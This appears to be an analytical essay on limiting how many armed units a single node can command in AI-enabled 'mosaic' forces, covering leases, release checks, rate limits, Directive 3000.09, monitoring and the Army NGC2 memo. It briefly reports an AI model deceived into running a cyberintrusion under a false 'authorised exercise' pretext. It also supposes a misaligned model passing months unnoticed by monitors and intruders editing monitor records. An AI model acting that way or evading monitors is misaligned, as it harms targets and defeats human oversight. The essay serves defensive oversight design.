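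The register is also a dangerous node, because an intruder who controlled it could issue certificates naming his own terminal as the commander of all 40 units. Requiring a second signature, from the commander giving up the units, would stop the intruder but would also prevent anyone from taking over a dead commander's units. Requiring signatures from two independent registers instead would avoid the problem, but would need more equipment and more messages.

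### Orders that expire

A cap does not count units that have passed to another commander but are still carrying out their previous commander's orders. In the six-period example, the first commander exchanges two of his ten units in each new period. If the departing units spend the next period finishing his orders, 12 units are working for him at once. If his orders never lapse, the number reaches 20 in the sixth period.

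The remedy is to make orders expire at handover, so that a unit drops any unfinished task when it accepts a new commander. The cap of ten then always holds, even if we count every unit acting on a commander's instructions.

Authority, like orders, can expire. Computer scientists call a grant that lapses unless renewed a *lease*. If a launcher's certificate lasts 30 minutes and the register stops renewing it, the launcher stops accepting its commander's orders when the certificate expires, without anyone having to send it a message.

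Leases depend on clocks. If a launcher's clock may be up to a minute slow, the register has to wait 31 minutes before giving the launcher to someone else, or two officers might briefly command it at the same time. An intruder who could slow the clock, perhaps by faking the satellite time signal, could stretch the lease. A clock that ignores radio signals resists this, but it drifts.

Some effects cannot expire after launch. A drone circling over its target can turn back, but a missile without a data link will keep flying toward the point its crew aimed at, no matter who commands the launcher by then.

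Expiry at handover also wastes effort. A drone 15 minutes into a 20-minute flight has to wait for its new commander to repeat the order. The pairing software could avoid moving units in the middle of a task, but then a hijacked commander could keep his units indefinitely by always giving them something to do. Leases also add radio traffic. Renewing authority over 40 units every ten minutes takes 240 messages an hour, and if the units reply, the enemy can locate them from their transmissions.

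### Weapons release checked outside the tasking system

A release check governs whether a weapon fires once an order has arrived. A separate computer between the unit's tasking software and its weapon lets the weapon fire only if some condition holds, such as a signature from a second officer whose key the tasking system never handles. If every shot needs that signature, an intruder at a commander's terminal cannot fire any weapon, so his reach is zero, although he can still move the units.

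The check can also apply to only some units. Planners might let three of each commander's ten units fire on his order alone and require a second signature for the other seven, which would limit his reach to three.

Having a second officer check each target would mostly take staff time. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the campaign against Iran. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 28 hours a day, so the force would need at least two such officers on duty around the clock. At 30 seconds each, one officer could finish in under three hours but would have little chance of noticing a mistake.

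The check fails if both officers rely on the same compromised information, because a false track that fools the commander will probably fool the other too. It also fails if one software update can alter both the tasking system and the computer that guards the weapon.

Burak Oktenli, who researches the control of autonomous systems, proposes a fuller version in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He begins with a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Attackers linked to a state had convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it carried out most of an intrusion against about 30 organisations. Oktenli concludes that safeguards inside a model miss what the model itself misses. He wants a mechanism outside the model, ideally anchored in hardware that the model cannot control, to decide whether each action is permitted.

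His second requirement is that a person has time to intervene. If a system acts by default while a person watches, anything it finishes before that person can step in happens without real authority. Oktenli would therefore make the system wait for a limited period before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrived. He would also set its freedom to act according to what the action could damage. An agent might reposition itself or collect sensor data without asking, but a person would have to approve a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. The operator would see only four outcomes: act, hand the decision to a human, hold, or abort.

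The proposal limits command reach because a hijacked planning program cannot fire a launcher that aborts without a person's approval. Analysts can establish this without understanding the program.

Classifying actions by their target deals less well with another problem Oktenli raises, that a series of harmless steps can add up to serious harm. It still judges actions one at a time, so a hijacked planner could use permitted repositioning to draw every missile boat away from the ships it was guarding.

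A running total would help enforce a ceiling. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a framework for governing military AI agents, scores each action from 0 to 1 by how hard it would be to undo and adds up the scores. When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have individual budgets of 5, which would allow 40 between them, but a group budget holds them to 25. Scoring is difficult because how hard an action is to undo can depend on what the enemy does. For example, moving a missile boat looks easy to undo unless the enemy attacks while it is away.

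### A limit on the rate of transfer

The register can also limit how many new units a commander receives in each period. Under a cap of ten, a limit of two new units per period keeps the total in the six-period example to at most 20, since the first commander starts with ten units and gains at most two in each of the five later periods. The table compares the devices, assuming that the rules otherwise allow any unit to go to any commander.

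| Devices in use | Most units held at once in the first six periods | Different units over six periods | Different units over sixteen periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Closed pools | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cap of ten, orders expire at handover | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Two new units per period, no cap | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Cap of ten, expiry, two new units per period | 10 | 20 | 40 |

A rate limit mainly gives the defenders time. An intruder who seizes the first commander's terminal gets ten units immediately. If the defenders remove him at the end of the third period, the limit holds his total to 14. With only the cap and expiry, he could have exchanged all his units twice and commanded 30 in total.

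The units can enforce a version of this limit with their own clocks, each rejecting a change of commander until it has spent three periods with its present one. Under a cap of ten, each of the commander's places can then have at most two occupants in six periods, which again gives 20, provided the clocks start at deployment. Without the cap, this rule would do little, because all 30 of the other commanders' units could join at the same time.

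Slow transfers hurt most when the force has to regroup. If one commander dies and the other three have room under their caps, they can take six of his ten units in the first period and the remaining four in the next. The patrol boat lieutenant, who took over four other units in the north within five minutes, would get two of them immediately and wait for the rest. If planners suspended the limit in emergencies, an intruder with a jammer could create an emergency whenever he wanted more units.

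### Lost communications

Radio silence is the hardest test for all these devices, because a mosaic force is supposed to keep fighting through it. Suppose headquarters learns at ten o'clock that an intruder controls the first commander's terminal, and it orders his ten units to stop obeying him. Jamming blocks half of all messages, and headquarters sends the order three times. If the losses are independent, each unit has a

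0.5³ = 12.5 percent

chance of missing every copy, so on average one or two of the ten go on obeying the intruder. In practice a unit close to the jammer will probably miss all three. For a ceiling, the assessor has to count every unit that has not confirmed the order.

A lease avoids the need to deliver a message, but designers have to decide what a unit does when it can't renew one.

| When the lease runs out, the unit | What the intruder keeps | What the mission loses |
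|---|---|---|
| Goes on obeying its last commander | Every unit he can still contact | Nothing |
| Finishes its current order and accepts no new one | The units he has already tasked | Any chance to respond to new targets |
| Stops and waits | Nothing, except weapons already launched | The attack in progress |

The navy captain must silence a radar by noon so that transport aircraft can pass. If jamming begins at 11:40 and her units stop and wait, the radar is still working when the aircraft arrive. If the units finish the order she approved, the attack goes ahead. That middle course seems the best general choice, because it carries out decisions a person has already made. But it also carries out any orders an intruder issued before the jamming began.

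Oktenli's rule that a weapon aborts if it receives no authorisation has the same weakness as stopping and waiting. He warns that the enemy can plan around supervision that is too slow. But an enemy who knows that a weapon aborts after a minute without approval can also jam the link for a minute whenever an attack approaches.

How much this matters depends on how heavily weapons rely on their links. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes most of today's unmanned systems as useless once jamming, terrain or distance cuts them off from their operators. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical as the US military prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It would have people exercise judgment mainly when they authorise force, before the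 weapon sets out. In that case, an order that expires too soon would defeat the weapon's purpose.

Under Sahoo's more cautious framework, an agent that misses a scheduled check-in with its operator may take only reversible actions until it regains contact. A launcher could move and keep tracking its target but could not fire.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator. This limit works much like an order that expires. Designers must also protect the weapon against tampering and give operators clear procedures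 for switching its functions on and off.

An *autonomous* weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three senior officials before fielding. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, mission or expected countermeasures take it outside its earlier approval.

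The directive leaves the problem of lost communications largely to designers and commanders. The Department of Defense's 2012 version was firmer. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost contact, it could not pick targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 version omits this rule, though the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits it to targets an operator has chosen. The 2023 text also explains that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target, so a weapon that always stopped when it lost contact would not automatically count as the safest design.

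None of this limits how many weapons one node may command. Reviewers examine each weapon system separately, so all 40 armed units could pass even if a single program had authority to task every one of them. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to exempt pairing software.

The exemption may not apply when software gives the order to fire. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new version dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person. If software chose a target and ordered a launcher to fire, no person would have selected that target, so on a literal reading the launcher and the software would together be an autonomous weapon system and would need senior approval.

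The CSIS analysis recommends that the Pentagon make this explicit by defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent, including software that directs a force, that can select and engage targets without a human operator. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would similarly have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark, a co-author of the CSBA report on mosaic warfare, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

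The directive may soon change anyway. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text may still be in force. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be *controllable*, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A program that could task all 40 armed units would meet that definition if someone was watching it and could step in.

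### Measuring reach during the operation

To monitor command reach, a force needs every armed unit to supply a log of the orders it has accepted, with the sender and time of each, and a list of the senders whose orders it would accept now. A monitoring program collects both, calculates the reach of every node and raises an alarm if any node exceeds its ceiling. The calculation is easy, since a force with 64 nodes and 40 armed units has 2,560 pairs to check.

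The list of accepted senders is more useful than the log. Suppose a faulty update at nine o'clock makes all ten of the first commander's units accept orders from the second commander too, and nobody uses this authority until an intruder does at eleven. The log shows nothing unusual for those two hours, but the list immediately shows the second commander's reach rising from 10 to 20. Neither record would reveal that a crew also obeys a familiar voice on the radio.

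Units that stop reporting create another gap in the monitor's count. If the monitor sees eight units under the first commander and five others in the force have gone silent, that commander might have gained all five. The safe figure is 13, and it rises as jamming silences more units. An assessor who trusts the cap can still use ten, so in this case a rule enforced at the weapons gives a better figure than the live data.

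The monitor can also test whether the rules still work. Sahoo proposes *control probes*, small and harmless corrections that an agent cannot tell apart from routine commands, to find out whether it still obeys. A force could do the reverse and test whether a launcher refuses unauthorized orders, by sending it a harmless one, such as a change of radio channel, from a terminal that has no authority over it. A refusal shows that the rule worked for that launcher at that moment.

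Sahoo's *control quality score* is the lowest of six measurements, each with a maximum of 1, so a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on another. The measurements include how well agents respond to corrections and how recently they have checked in. In a worked scenario, eight surveillance drones start with a score of 0.92. At 23 minutes an adversary feeds them false sensor data, three drones accept it, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the data, but one drone only partly complies. At 28 minutes the score reaches 0.58, and the system restricts all eight to reversible actions.

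Sahoo invented the scenario and its numbers to show how the parts fit together. Even so, five minutes pass between the first alarm and the restriction, and armed drones could fire in that time. The score also does not measure authority. A program that answers every correction promptly would score well whether it could task one launcher or 40.

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which replaces periodic checklists with continuous assessment of its computer systems in general. Under the older Risk Management Framework, officials typically reviewed a system's documents and authorised it for a fixed term, often three years. The Construct covers a system from design through testing and operation, and uses automated monitoring to keep its risk assessment up to date.

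Fixed terms suit battlefield software badly because it changes so often. The XVIII Airborne Corps produced 62 updates in ten months, and the pace will probably increase. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026.

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes continuous assessment in NGC2, the Army's new command system. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said that security teams scan new software continuously during integration and use. Joe Welch, who leads the modernisation of command and control, said that every application also goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences alongside exercises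 and passed its findings to the developers.

These checks look mainly for flaws that would let an intruder in. They would not necessarily reveal excessive reach, because a launcher that accepts orders from too many headquarters may be running code that works exactly as designed.

### Monitoring and the decision to deploy

An official who approves a force because it will be monitored is relying on measurements that will not be taken until the force is operating.

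Suppose that defenders need ten minutes to notice an intruder and five more to cut him off. If he has seized a program with a reach of 40 units, he can order all of them to fire in the first minute, and the monitor will record the attack without stopping it. If the program can task only ten units, and seven of those need a second officer's signature, he can fire the weapons of at most three. The intruder and the monitor are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from limits that designers set before deployment.

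The ten minutes are also an estimate, probably from exercises in which a friendly team played the intruder. A more patient intruder might do nothing unusual until he was ready to attack. A misaligned model could behave exactly as its commanders wanted for months, and the monitor would have nothing to detect. A ceiling such as "14 units if the defenders evict him by the end of the third period" is therefore only as reliable as the guess that they will evict him by then.

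The monitor's reports also travel over the same radio links as the force's own traffic, and jamming is most likely during an attack. If the monitor runs on the same data layer as the tasking system, an intruder in that layer might be able to edit the monitor's records.

Monitoring helps justify keeping a force in the field because live records can show when an assumption behind the ceiling has failed, such as that units refuse forbidden orders or that the list of nodes is complete. An official could approve deployment on the condition that a unit stops accepting orders as soon as a probe shows that it obeys the wrong sender. The official would still need a proved ceiling to know how much damage an intruder could do before the next probe.

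### The Army memo of September 2025

The Army's experience shows that monitoring can be missing when a system first reaches soldiers. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo about the NGC2 prototype. The 4th Infantry Division fired live artillery with that prototype the same month.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* carries a Reuters account of the memo. Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what and that "we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity code flaws, and three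 others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain lasting, undetectable access.

Anduril, the lead contractor, replied that the report was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir, whose software is also part of the system, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped rank and fix security problems. According to The Sunday Guardian, he later told Reuters that he thought only one application still had some issues.

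The Army also told Breaking Defense, which first reported the memo, that it had reduced the risks (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Collins (2025) reports that Garciga's office worked with the developer to fix the vulnerabilities.

These replies are believable. The memo described an early prototype, and security reviews are meant to find such problems. The memo also concerned access to data and applications, and no published account shows that an ordinary user could have ordered a howitzer to fire.

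Still, several of the five devices need the missing controls. A platform that lets every user open everything cannot keep a tasking pool closed unless the howitzer crews enforce the pool themselves. Without logs, the platform has no record of who ordered what, so nobody could recompute a node's reach. The Army would have had to rely on the crews and fire direction officers, who at that stage still decided whether to fire.

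"Outdated snapshot" is a fair objection to using the memo as evidence about the system today, but a favourable assessment also goes out of date with the next update. The Army has kept testing since the memo. GAO reports that after an exercise in early 2026, Army evaluators listed system vulnerabilities and degraded communications among the subjects for future tests, and noted that the exercise had not pushed the network to its full capacity.
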